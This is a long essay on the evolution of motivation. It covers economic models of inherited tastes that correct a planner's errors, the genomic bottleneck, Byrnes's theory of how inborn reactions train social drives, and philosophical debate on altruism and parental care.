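Here the error is the same size in every case, but it usually varies. Suppose that when the agent estimates the advantage of eating at δ, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5δ, so the estimates are exaggerated as well as skewed. The best taste is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the agent's estimates average 0.6, the true advantage averages only 0.4, so the agent overrates eating on the whole. It would still do better with a taste that pushes it to eat more, because it underrates eating in the close cases that a taste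 can affect.

The less informative the agent's estimates are, the stronger the taste should be. If the true advantage were 0.1 + 0.05δ, the formula would give a taste of 2. Since no estimated disadvantage can exceed 1, the agent would accept every time. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this to blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds, presumably because hardly anyone ever had good evidence that they shouldn't blink.

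### Why better judgement does not remove the need

Selection could also improve the agent's judgement, but Samuelson and Swinkels assume that it can do so only up to a point, because the agent has to turn all its evidence into estimates by the same rule, however reliable each piece is. They give an example in which no improvement to that rule would help. The agent can see exactly how likely it is to reproduce if it eats, and this probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it doesn't eat, the probability is always one-third, but the agent sees only an uninformative number, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without a taste, the agent picks the option with the higher number. Any rule that turns higher numbers into higher estimates leads to the same choices.

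In this example, an agent without a taste reproduces 50 per cent of the time. With a taste of one-third, the best value, it reproduces about 52.5 per cent of the time, and a perfectly informed agent would reproduce about 55.6 per cent of the time. The taste recovers a little under half of what the agent loses through ignorance. It can't recover the rest because it makes the agent more inclined to eat even on days when eating is a mistake.

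A perfectly informed agent does best if it wants only descendants, because any other taste could only mislead it. A taste for eating of 0.1, for example, would make it eat when the true advantage of eating was −0.05. Samuelson and Swinkels also take people's many tastes as a sign that people process information badly. This inference is weaker, because people may have kept their tastes from ancestors who could hardly plan at all.

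A taste can also help an agent that estimates correctly but sometimes chooses the wrong option. *Preferences as Heuristics* (Mohlin and Rigos, 2024) models an agent that is more likely to pick the better of two options when the difference between them is larger, but can always make a mistake. A taste for acting makes the agent miss fewer good opportunities and take more bad ones.

An inherited taste can help an agent that makes mistakes. For example, if eating is worth 1 on three days out of four and −1 on the fourth, an agent that makes the right choice 73 per cent of the time gains about 0.48 a day on average, while always eating would bring 0.5. These figures use the logit rule, a standard formula for such errors that Mohlin and Rigos use as an example. The best taste adds about 1.3 to the perceived value of eating and raises the average gain to 0.54. Mohlin and Rigos prove that an agent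 that makes no mistakes would not benefit from such a bias. They mainly apply the model to culture, using it to explain why people dislike lying more in some countries than in others, but they note that it also applies to biological evolution.

### What the taste has to supply

If a taste only makes up for what the agent fails to understand, its strength need not match the importance of the action it encourages. Courtship can matter as much to reproduction as sex does. But as Samuelson and Swinkels point out, a person who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship. A taste for sex is still useful, because an agent that could work out how to get sex might still badly misjudge its benefits.

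This also helps explain why people fear some dangers more than others. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why so many people are afraid of snakes and so few of mushrooms, when both can kill. They imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and otherwise gives no sign of danger, and a mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is twice as likely to kill as crossing the swamp once, but someone who wrongly thinks the mushroom is safe will almost certainly fall ill, survive and stop eating it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe will keep crossing, and after 1,000 crossings the chance of having died is about 63 per cent. An inborn fear is most useful against dangers like the swamp, where each safe encounter would reassure people that there is no danger.

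The strength of a desire may also depend on whether its object is in view. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that hunting conditions changed quickly in ways a hunter could observe, while the risk of famine and the value of a meal stayed much the same for generations. A hunter's doubts about a particular hunt would therefore be more reliable than her doubts about eating a steak in front of her. In one of their examples, the best incentive to accept is 3/8 when the food is in sight and 1/8 when it isn't. An agent has both incentives if it gains 1/8 from eating and loses 1/4 from passing up food it can see. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why cashews are harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry. The explanation is plausible, but they support it with everyday examples and studies of temptation in general, and do not measure how reliable people's judgement was in either setting.

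### Fitness plus a taste

Rayo and Robson reach a similar result for decisions about how much to do, such as how much fat to store for the winter. In their model, fitness depends on the action and on some fact about the world that nobody knows exactly, such as how hard the winter will be. Inherited information and the individual's own observations are each some evidence about that fact. The inherited information can affect the individual only by shaping what she wants.

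Their theorem says that the individual will make the best choice possible, given both kinds of evidence, if she maximizes

*U* = fitness + α(action),

where α is an inherited liking for some levels of the action over others. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- Stronger evidence of either kind points towards a higher value of the unknown fact, such as a harder winter.
- Extra action brings smaller and smaller benefits and eventually does harm.
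- The higher the unknown fact, the more an extra unit of action is worth.
- If there are several actions, doing more of one never makes another less worthwhile.

When there are several actions, α is the sum of separate likings, one for each action. Rayo and Robson also show that an individual who wanted only fitness would almost never make the best choice, because they would ignore the inherited evidence.

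Their simplest example is easy to follow with some numbers. Suppose fitness falls with the square of the difference between the fat a woman stores and the amount the winter will require. Ancestral experience points to 10 kilograms, and the signs she can see this autumn point to 6. If the ancestral evidence is three times as precise, it should get three-quarters of the weight, so she should store 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 kilograms. If she wanted only fitness, she would store 6. She will store 9 if she also has a taste for being near 10 kilograms, with

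*U* = fitness − 3(*x* − 10)²,

where *x* is the amount she stores. If the signs pointed to 2 kilograms, the same taste would lead her to store 8, so she still responds to what she sees.

The multiplier of 3 in the formula is the precision of the inherited evidence relative to her own. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers pose more danger overall. People rarely have a good enough reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so a strong inherited fear serves them well. They often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether crossing is safe depends on the river.

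The woman in the example still wants fitness. So does every agent in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, where reproducing has a value of 1 and an agent that gave it no value would do worse. Both models therefore explain why someone would want food as well as offspring, but not why almost no animal seems to want offspring as such, or why people who use contraception don't usually feel they are giving up one thing they want for another.

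Rayo and Robson's formula gives no weight to fitness only if the inherited evidence is infinitely more precise than the individual's own. The woman would then store 10 kilograms whatever the autumn was like. This case can't be the usual explanation, because people and animals adjust their behaviour to local conditions all the time.

A better answer is that the fitness term may be present in another form. Rayo and Robson point out that their formula is only one way to write the utility function. In their model, fitness depends on the action and the state of the world, so utility could be written in terms of those two without a separate fitness term. In the winter example, the woman might dislike both being hungry in February and carrying more weight than she needs. If these dislikes were strong enough and in the right proportion, she would make the same choices without thinking about reproduction.

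Robson and Robalino describe an agent that chooses which foods to look for, where to look and how to divide its time. The rate at which it has offspring depends on how much of each food it gets. The best places to look change too fast for selection to build in the right choice, but the agent can observe them. It does best if it values each combination of foods by how many offspring that combination tends to produce. The agent then wants a balanced diet and uses its own knowledge only to find one.

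This agent would gain nothing by also wanting offspring, because it knows nothing about reproduction that its tastes don't already reflect. A fitness goal would help an agent that knew more, such as a woman who realized that a baby born during the current drought would probably die. The loss from lacking that goal would therefore depend on how often ancestral people knew such things and could act on them. The models can't settle that, and they also leave out how hard it is to build a fitness goal into a brain and to learn from a few births.

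### Selection without a designer

These models calculate the best utility function as if natural selection were a designer choosing it. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, don't believe evolution literally solves a maximization problem. They have in mind a population in which people inherit different utility functions, and the functions that lead to more offspring become more common. If each type's success doesn't depend on how common the other types are, and mutation supplies enough variety, the type with the highest expected fitness will end up dominating. Calculating the best utility function is a quicker way to identify that type.

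The shortcut is reasonable in the Samuelson and Swinkels model because an agent whose taste for steak is too weak benefits from any small increase, so selection can reach the best taste in small steps. It is less safe for a drive such as desire for status, because the benefit of competing for rank depends on how hard everyone else competes.

Maximizing the average number of offspring can also fail when many individuals share the same luck. In a review of Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Birch reports the philosopher's view that selection reliably maximizes a quantity only under restrictive assumptions. Birch retells an example in which animals of type A have 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, while those of type B have 1 or 8. A averages 5 offspring and B averages 4.5. If all the A animals have a good or a bad year together, while each B animal's luck is independent,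 B multiplies by about 4.5 every generation. A multiplies by 9 in good years and by 1 in bad ones, which over time works out to 3 per generation, the square root of 9 × 1. After ten generations with equal numbers of good and bad years, B will have grown about 58 times as much as A.

An animal that wanted to maximize its expected number of offspring would choose A, and its lineage would dwindle relative to the others. This is a reason not to measure success by expected offspring when a drought or a hard winter affects everyone. It is consistent with the idea that inherited tastes can make up for missing knowledge, and it adds a case in which they would help, since an individual could hardly learn from one life how its whole lineage fares in bad years.

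### Did tastes evolve to correct planning?

Historical evidence is harder to supply. Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* criticized earlier papers in which Robson used the principal-agent comparison. Robson had argued that creatures with tastes and the ability to choose flexibly would out-reproduce automata with fixed responses. Vromen objected that there was no evidence our ancestors ever competed with such automata. He also argued that Robson credited early creatures with so much reasoning ability that he was explaining the advantages of intelligence and taking the tastes for granted.

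The later models are open to a similar complaint. Samuelson and Swinkels begin with an agent that already forms estimates and wants to reproduce, and ask whether a taste for food would help it. But animals probably had something like a taste for food long before any could estimate their chances of reproducing. So the model can show that tastes are still useful to a planner, but not that they first evolved for that reason.

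In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* (2015), the computer scientists Korb and Brumley accept the account's central idea, which they call Gap Theory, that tastes make up for errors in predicting fitness. But they reject a further claim, which they attribute to the economists, that how much animals enjoy an action is unrelated to how much it contributes to fitness. They think that feelings evolved before prediction, and that animals that enjoyed harmful actions died out, so enjoyment and fitness have been linked from the start.

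This criticism mostly doesn't apply. Samuelson and Swinkels say that actions with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility, and that people unsurprisingly have strong urges to eat certain foods and flee dangerous animals. In the abstract that Korb and Brumley quote from a 2014 version of their paper, Rayo and Robson deny that the strength of a preference is proportional to its contribution to fitness, but they don't say that the two are unrelated.

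Korb and Brumley also ran a simulation in which agents on a grid chose between two actions and sometimes reproduced. Agents' taste for an action correlated negatively with fitness when they overrated that action and positively when they underrated it. Both correlations were tiny, with a magnitude of about 0.012. In a second experiment, agents evolved a stronger taste for an action if their tastes began evolving before their predictions did.

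However, the two actions' chances of success stayed the same throughout each run. Samuelson and Swinkels had noted that the problem is trivial in that case, because selection can reward the better action every time. An agent in such a world needs no judgement, so we can learn little from the simulation about how taste and judgement should share a decision. Korb and Brumley make a better point about memory. The model's agent judges each situation only from what it perceives at the time, but many animals remember what happened last time. An animal that remembers which foods made it ill has less need to inherit a distaste for them, although memory can't protect it the first time it eats one.

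## How the genome can encode a cue and why an abstract goal is harder

If inherited tastes correct a planner's mistakes, selection should favour whichever taste corrects them best, but it can only act on the variants that mutation produces, so a useful motivation may never evolve. Its *encoding cost*, the amount of genetic structure needed to specify it, might be too high. Or it might need little genetic structure but be unlikely to evolve because the first steps towards it would do an animal no good. *Mutational accessibility* is how likely a trait is to arise through small heritable changes, none of which is selected against.

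### Short to state but hard to reach

A giraffe's voice box is close to its brain, but one of the nerves that control it takes a detour of several metres, down the neck, around a large artery near the heart and back up. Giraffes inherited this layout from fish, in which the corresponding nerve passes behind an artery on a short route to the gills. As necks grew longer, a slightly longer nerve worked at every stage. A direct route would be easier to describe, but the nerve would have to get to the other side of the artery, and a nerve that got only partway would leave the animal worse off. Engineers call a design that has been patched repeatedly but never redrawn a kludge.

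Human motivation seems to have some patches too. People have a general sexual desire and apparently a separate mechanism that weakens it towards those they grew up with. A planner that wanted healthy descendants and understood inbreeding would not need this patch, because the same goal would lead it to seek other partners and avoid siblings. But selection could add the patch to a desire that already existed.

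Natural selection can easily produce a stronger liking for sugar. Once a taste receptor has any connection to the brain's reward circuits, a mutation can strengthen the connection slightly, so that the animal eats slightly more sugar. If this gives it 1 per cent more offspring than its rivals, the ratio of animals with the mutation to animals without it grows by 1 per cent each generation, and the mutation spreads from 1 per cent of the population to half of it in about 460 generations. Further small increases can spread in the same way until a stronger liking stops helping.

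To have fitness as a goal, an animal needs a concept of reproductive success, beliefs about how to achieve it, and a link from that concept to its motivation. Each part is of little use to the animal without the others. If the goal depended on two new mutations, each useless alone and each occurring in one birth in a million, both would arise together in only one newborn in a trillion. Only about 100 billion people have ever been born.

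This calculation exaggerates the difficulty. A harmless mutation can persist by luck for many generations, until a carrier has a child with someone who carries the other mutation. Some of the parts would have evolved for other reasons, since planning and a good understanding of the world help an animal find food and avoid predators. By the time people could think about having many descendants, the main part missing was a connection that made them want what they were thinking about.

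### How much a genome can specify

Such a connection seems to need very little of the genome, but a complete list of the brain's connections would not fit. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) compared the size of such a list with the genome's capacity. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the units of DNA. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte.

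The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections, or synapses. Picking out one neuron takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little over 100 billion. Naming the target of each of the 100 trillion synapses would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, even without recording their strengths.

The tiny worm *C. elegans* doesn't have this problem. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much space the worm's neural connections would need, at one bit for each pair of neurons.

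| | Worm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | about 100 billion |
| Bits in the genome | 200 million | 6 billion |
| Bits needed to list the connections | 90,000 | 3,700 trillion |
| Genome compared with the list | about 2,000 times larger | about 600,000 times smaller |

Zador calls the human shortfall the *genomic bottleneck*. Because of it, the genome must contain rules for growing a brain, rather than a wiring diagram. A very short rule, such as one that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, can apply to any number of neurons.

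Simple rules like that one produce repetitive networks, so Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a compact code could produce a network with a particular skill. They labeled every neuron in an artificial network with ten binary digits. A second, much smaller network calculated the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. The small network represented the genome, and the large one represented the brain.

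The large network had 636,010 parameters and learned to recognize handwritten digits with 98 per cent accuracy. The researchers alternated between training it and adjusting the small network, which served as the "genome", to reproduce its connections. Eventually, a small network with 1,973 parameters could generate a large one that recognized 94 per cent of digits before any training of its own, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. With only 613 parameters in the small network, the large one still recognized 79 per cent.

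The experiment makes it more plausible that a small genome can specify a complicated innate ability, but it is weaker evidence about how such a code evolves. The researchers trained both networks by gradient descent, and what the large network learned in one generation altered the "genome" of the next, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. The compression on this task was also at most about 1,000-fold, far short of 600,000-fold. The inherited skill was narrow, too. When trained on pictures of clothing, the digit-recognizing network learned somewhat more slowly than a network that started from random connections.

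The human genome is too small to list every synapse in a human brain, but this bottleneck does not rule out any particular motivation, because a single motivation might need only a tiny part of the genome. Genome size can also evolve. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. A genome that large would still be about 15,000 times too small to list our synapses, but it would have plenty of room for extra drives, so lack of room does not seem to be why we don't have them.

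Animals can inherit elaborate behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows whose tunnels differ in length and layout. Zador describes experiments in which mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dug burrows typical of their own species.

How hard a goal is to encode also depends on what the brain already contains. Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, is only a few symbols long, but a reader must know what the letters stand for to understand it. Similarly, a programmer can write "count the trees in this picture" in one line if someone else has already written a program that recognizes trees. A fitness goal could be just as easy to encode in a brain that already had a concept of descendants, provided that the genome could link the goal to that concept.

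### Concepts without a fixed address

The genome can easily build a connection to the sweet receptor, which sits on a particular kind of cell in a predictable place. A learned concept is harder to connect to because it has no such place. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes (2022), a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives the example of a remark about politics by an acquaintance, Rita. The remark stings because it implies that she thinks the listener is stupid. But the listener learned everything he knows about Rita, politics and tactful English during his lifetime, and some pattern of activity in his cortex now represents the insult. Byrnes asks how the genome could have connected that pattern to an inborn wish to be liked.

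He calls this a *symbol grounding problem* because the brain must somehow connect its learned symbols to inborn reactions. It can also be called an addressing problem, since the genome would have to specify the location of a concept that doesn't exist at birth and may end up in different neurons in different people.

Some AI safety researchers conclude that the genome can't specify a circuit that responds specifically to thoughts of death, family or someone's higher status. They think it can specify only learning machinery and fairly simple reactions to what the senses detect, and that people's more abstract values develop from these. If they are right, the genome couldn't directly encode a desire for descendants either.

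One reply is that the genome could identify a concept by examples. For instance, it could store a few compressed images of trees. Once the brain had matured, some process could feed it the images and find the neurons that responded most strongly. An abstract concept such as death might be identified the same way, as whatever follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and stops a lion from being dangerous. The examples would only need to fit that concept better than any other.

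This is possible in principle, but it requires a mechanism that can present the examples to a finished brain and read out the result, and nobody has found one. Death is also a poor candidate for such a mechanism. Children often have to learn from adults that death is not a long sleep, and even without an inborn fear of death, anyone who wants to keep seeing friends and eating good food has a reason to avoid dying.

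Goslings do something similar when they imprint on a parent, learning from an example in their surroundings. Byrnes suggests that between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude inborn detector responds to anything roughly mother-like and trains a second circuit to recognize that object's appearance in detail. The training stops when this period ends. On this account, the genome doesn't need to describe the mother in advance, because it specifies when the second circuit learns, what trains it and where its output goes. The method can fail, since goslings can also imprint on boots and boxes.

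### The objection from heritability

Some evolutionary psychologists think the addressing problem proves far less than its supporters claim. They argue that mutations alter how brains develop and that the alterations that lead to better behaviour spread, so adult concepts never have to be copied back into the genome. They also point out that hands evolved even though nobody can trace every step from genes to a hand. This is a good reason not to call an inborn abstract desire impossible. But a hand grows in the same place on every body, so the comparison does not explain how development could link a desire to a concept that forms in a different place in each brain.

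The objectors also point out that people's values are heritable. Twin studies show genetic influences on almost every psychological trait, including political and religious attitudes, and the heritability of many traits rises between childhood and adulthood. If genes supplied only a few crude rewards and experience shaped everything else, one might expect genetic influence to fade as experience accumulated.

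Heritability can't settle the question, because it measures differences between people. It is the variation that goes with genetic differences, divided by all the variation in a population:

*h*² = *V*(genetic) / *V*(total).

The number of fingers people have depends heavily on genes, but its heritability can be low, because many people who don't have ten lost some in accidents. A desire that everyone inherited equally would have a heritability of zero. A trait can also be heritable when no gene specifies its content. A child who by temperament finds strict rules comforting might join a strict religion only after she leaves home and encounters one. Her genes would then influence her religion more at thirty than at ten, without encoding anything about it.

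### Sutskever's puzzle

The desire for status is hard to explain if the genome can encode only simple cues. People seem to want status partly for its own sake, yet no sense organ detects it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, discussed this problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He found it easy to imagine how evolution could make people want food that smells good, because a smell is a chemical and the genome could connect its sensor to the brain's dopamine neurons. But caring about social standing requires the brain to combine many pieces of information, and he could not see how the genome would make the result of such a large computation desirable. He was also impressed that evolution had apparently done this fairly recently and very reliably, since even people with serious emotional problems tend to care what others think.

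Sutskever offered one theory and then rejected it. Neurons mostly communicate with their neighbours, so those that do related work form regions, and the regions lie in roughly the same places in most people. Evolution might therefore have made activity at a fixed location in the brain rewarding. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted this. In people born blind, other senses take over the visual areas, yet he would be surprised if blind people didn't want to be liked. Sutskever thought an even stronger counterexample was that some children have half their brain removed, and the regions that were in the missing half develop in the other one.

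These cases are strong evidence against a fixed set of coordinates, and weaker evidence against a looser theory in which the genome favours connections from a general area and learning determines the specific connections. But a region contains many neurons, and activity in a region that handles social information might mean admiration or contempt. Even in a typical brain, some further process would have to distinguish the two.

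### How simple reactions could train abstract desires

Byrnes has proposed such a process, most recently in a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts life with largely random connections and builds the person's understanding of the world. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies. It produces inborn reactions, such as flinching, and sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

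His explanation of a fear of spiders shows how the two could work together.

1. The steering subsystem has its own crude senses. One part of the brainstem, the superior colliculus, can respond to a small dark shape that scuttles, and trigger a flinch. It has no concept of a spider, so it also reacts to centipedes and misses a venomous spider that keeps still.
2. A group of neurons in the amygdala or striatum learns to predict the flinch. Its inputs come from the cortex, where the concept of a spider develops, and its output goes to the circuit that produces the reaction. Whenever a flinch follows, the active inputs that helped to predict it become stronger.
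3. Before long, the predictor can set off the alarm by itself. The person shudders on hearing that there is a spider on her back, although her brainstem has detected nothing.

This avoids the addressing problem. The genome specifies which reaction the predictor learns to anticipate and where its output goes, but the predictor can learn to use the relevant concept wherever it forms. If surgeons remove half of someone's cortex, her predictors could learn from the other half, because the hypothalamus and brainstem remain in place.

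The predictor could also learn the wrong thing. If the person is daydreaming about a singer when the spider appears, she might come to fear the singer. Byrnes answers that the reflex that turns her eyes to the spider also forces her attention onto it, so the daydream has ended by the time the predictor learns. She might still become slightly wary of the exercise bike the spider was sitting on, but later encounters with harmless bikes would weaken that association.

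Status is harder to explain because it depends on what other people feel. According to Byrnes, a person first learns to recognize feelings in herself. Her cortex forms a concept of pleasure from her own experience, and a predictor learns that her steering subsystem registers pleasure when this concept is active. The predictor learns only while she is attending to her own body.

Now suppose a colleague walks in smiling. Inborn detectors for faces and voices set off a social reflex that briefly takes her attention away from her own feelings. Her concept of pleasure may still become active, this time because the colleague looks pleased. The predictor responds as usual, but because the social reflex is also active, an inborn circuit can treat its signal as the colleague's pleasure instead of her own.

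In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that this circuit makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and an enemy's unpleasant. It reacts most strongly when an encounter feels important, as with a boss. It is also especially active during eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about whoever is looking back. Over many such moments, a person would learn to want others to be pleased with *her*, especially those who matter to her. A similar circuit that responded to other people's fear could produce a desire for dominance.

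If this is right, the genome encodes detectors for faces and voices and a few circuits that react to feelings, but no concept of status. A person learns through those circuits to want a better job title or a higher chess rating. Voices and touch can trigger the social reflex in someone who is blind, so sight is not essential.

### The evidence for Byrnes's proposal

Byrnes says he is very confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and much less sure of the particular circuits for compassion and admiration, and the evidence weakens in the same order.

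Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs the organization Convergent Research, set out the case for the theory in the magazine Asterisk. He cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. In an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he explained that an inborn circuit needs neurons that find the right partners without learning, probably through proteins on their surfaces. Many specialized circuits would therefore need many types of cell, while a learning system can repeat the same few. The finding fits Byrnes's division of the brain, but these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which need specialized cells whether or not Byrnes is right about social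 drives.

Songbirds provide more direct evidence that a reward can depend on something learned, although a remembered sound is much simpler than another individual's opinion. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. The young bird's dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorized song or strays further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The genome can't contain the particular song, so the bird must be born with a way to make matching a remembered song rewarding.

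Marblestone also cites work on flies and mice. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, roughly as one would expect if the brain trained many separate predictors. In mice, Catherine Dulac's laboratory found circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and company more attractive afterwards. These results make it plausible that the hypothalamus can generate social drives, but a mouse can't sense its reputation directly, as it can the presence of other mice.

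Nobody has yet identified a predictor for admiration or traced one to a reward circuit. Byrnes suggests starting with the cells that detect faces and testing each group of neurons they connect to. Marblestone expects a proper test to need large brain-mapping projects and take years.

The theory is also hard to refute. If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for admiration, one might expect people with a lot of one to have a lot of the other, but Byrnes's impression is that the two vary fairly independently. He explains this by differences in which situations trigger the circuit. Someone who reacts only to direct eye contact, for example, would learn to want admiration more than to feel compassion. That could be true, but it allows the theory to fit almost any combination of the two traits. He makes one riskier prediction, that thrill-seekers and others who are not easily aroused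 will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he has not checked it.

### Could the same route have produced a fitness goal?

If inborn reactions can train a desire for status, perhaps they could also have trained a desire for reproductive success. But according to Byrnes's argument about learning, a predictor can't find the right concept without feedback on when it was correct, and that feedback must come from something an inborn circuit can detect.

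Babies are a better source of training than giving birth, which is too rare and, as Marblestone also points out, comes too late. A child in a small community sees and hears other people's babies almost every day, and an inborn response to their faces could train a predictor long before she can conceive. By adulthood, the predictor might respond to the thought of a baby of her own, producing something very like baby fever.

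Selection could have gone further. If the brain estimates how closely related each familiar person is, as Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides proposed, a circuit could use that estimate to make the sight of a thriving infant more rewarding when the infant is close kin. A grandmother with this circuit would enjoy her grandchildren more than her neighbours' and might come to want more of them. The circuit could evolve in small, useful steps, since a slightly stronger response to young relatives would lead to slightly better care. It would often produce the same behaviour as a crude fitness goal.

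A drive learned by such a predictor would still be a proxy drive. For most of human history, the babies a woman cared for and the babies who carried her genes were largely the same, so the predictor could have done equally well by responding to either concept. When the two differ, the training signal favours the babies she cares for, because her inborn detectors respond to them. An adopted baby in her arms would keep training the predictor, while a genetic child she had never met would not. This fits the strong attachment of adoptive parents and most men's lack of interest in donating sperm.

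No inborn detector could respond to the other parts of fitness. People can't see their descendants three generations later or sense whether their lineage is growing faster than others. They can think about these things, and may enjoy doing so if it brings children to mind, but if they preferred two well-loved children to six, no signal would correct that preference.

A full fitness goal would also have to replace the other drives, and selection could hardly have removed those gradually. An ancestor who felt a little less hunger, and relied a little more on reasoning about how food would affect her descendants, would have done worse unless her reasoning was already good enough to compensate. A desire for children could spread alongside hunger and fear, but a mutation that weakened either of those drives would usually have left its bearer with fewer offspring.

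## Selection acts on results and not on motives

A mutation that weakened hunger would not harm its carriers if they ate just as well for some other reason. More generally, two organisms that behave alike in every situation their lineage meets are equally fit, whatever their motives, provided that neither motive takes more resources to build and run.

Suppose that *p*(*s*) is how often situation *s* comes up, *b*(*s*) is what an animal with a given motive does in it, and *w* is what that behaviour adds to its fitness. If the contributions from different situations simply add up, the animal's fitness is

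*W* = Σ *p*(*s*) *w*(*s*, *b*(*s*)) − *k*,

where *k* is the cost of the brain machinery behind the motive. The motive affects fitness only through *b* and *k*. Two motives that lead to the same behaviour wherever *p* is above zero, at the same cost, are therefore equally fit, even if they would lead to opposite behaviour in a situation that no ancestor ever met.

The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through a stack of sieves with smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. Sober calls this selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because a ball's size is what lets it through. Likewise, when a parent feeds a hungry child, there is selection *for* the feeding, but only selection *of* whatever motive produced it.

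### Three parents and a hungry baby

Ann, Beth and Cora each have a hungry baby. Ann feeds hers because she loves it and wants it to be well. Beth finds the crying unbearable and wants her own distress to end. Cora wants to spread her genes and knows that a starved baby won't help. If all three feed their babies equally well, they will leave the same number of descendants on average. They behave differently only in less common situations.

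| Situation | Ann (love) | Beth (own distress) | Cora (genes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baby cries from hunger | Feeds it | Feeds it | Feeds it |
| Drinking would end her distress more easily than feeding the baby | Feeds it | Drinks | Feeds it |
| She learns that a hospital swapped her baby for another | Feeds it | Feeds it | Looks for her own baby |
| She learns that the baby will never be able to have children | Feeds it | Feeds it | Favours another child |

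Ancestral parents could sometimes escape a crying baby, but they almost never had the information in the last two rows. Cora's goal would therefore have given her very little advantage over Ann.

It would also have lost her very little. A commenter in the online discussion *Are humans misaligned with evolution* points out that human genes have made many copies of themselves without giving people the goal of copying them. This shows that a fitness goal was unnecessary, but love was unnecessary too, since Beth's distress would have been enough. If equal fitness were the whole explanation, we would expect motives to vary, with some animals wanting to spread their genes. Researchers have the same difficulty with a trained AI model, because good behaviour during training is compatible with many aims.

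When two motives are equally good for fitness, how often mutation produces each one can affect which evolves. A population of *N* animals has 2*N* copies of each gene. If mutation produces a certain motive at a rate of *u* per copy, about 2*Nu* new mutants appear in each generation. If the new motive is exactly as good as the old one, each mutant has a 1/(2*N*) chance of eventually taking over by luck. Multiplying the two gives a replacement rate of *u* per generation, so a motive that mutation produces 100 times as often is 100 times as likely to replace the existing one. A drive attached to a cue could therefore evolve in place of an equally effective fitness goal because it is simpler to encode and mutation produces it more often. A drive that evolved first also has an advantage, since a rival that is no better can displace it only by luck.

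### The argument that love is more reliable

Philosophers have put much more effort into choosing between Ann and Beth. In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that natural selection is unlikely to have given people purely selfish motives. They distinguished *ultimate* desires, for things a person wants for their own sake, from *instrumental* desires, for things she wants as a means to something else. A psychological altruist has an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. A hedonist ultimately wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, and helps others when she thinks it will bring her either.

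Sober and Wilson needed a way to choose between motives that usually produce the same behaviour. Their method also applies to Cora, although the debate isn't directly about fitness goals, since both kinds of parent have proxy drives. For each motive, they asked whether it was available (whether some ancestors had it), how reliably it produced parental care, and how much energy it took to build and maintain.

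In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, a critique of Sober and Wilson's argument, Stich (2006) explains that they saw no reason to think altruism was less available than hedonism or used more energy, so their case rests on reliability. They thought the most reliable arrangement was probably a mixture, in which parents love their children and also feel bad when their children are in trouble.

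Believing her child needs help might not always make Beth feel bad enough to help. Sober and Wilson point out that a hedonist's pleasure in seeing her children do well has to exceed her pleasure in chocolate ice cream or a massage, which might be tricky to arrange. Stich replies that fear has the same weakness, since seeing a tiger has to frighten someone far more than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. Selection could in principle have given people an unemotional desire to protect themselves, yet it produced fear. The philosopher Edouard Machery adds that an altruist needs careful adjustment too, because her love for her child has to outweigh everything else she wants.

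Sober and Wilson also argue that two motives are safer than one. If love and distress each fail to move a parent one time in 20, and they fail independently, both will fail only one time in 400. However, both depend on the parent believing that her child needs help. If she also fails to notice the need one time in 20, having both motives reduces her failures to help from about 9.8 per cent to 5.2 per cent, a much smaller improvement. Stich's own objection is that backups take resources and selection often doesn't produce them. People have no spare heart, for example. Nobody has measured whether a second parental motive would have been worth the resources it required.

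Learning creates a more serious problem for hedonism. If Beth looks after a sick baby for a month and feels no better, she may conclude from experience that helping doesn't relieve her distress, and stop. Stich points out that she might instead conclude that she chose the wrong way to help, but he agrees that her care depends on a belief that misleading evidence or a bad theory could destroy. Ann's care doesn't depend on any belief about her own feelings.

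### Beliefs that experience cannot change

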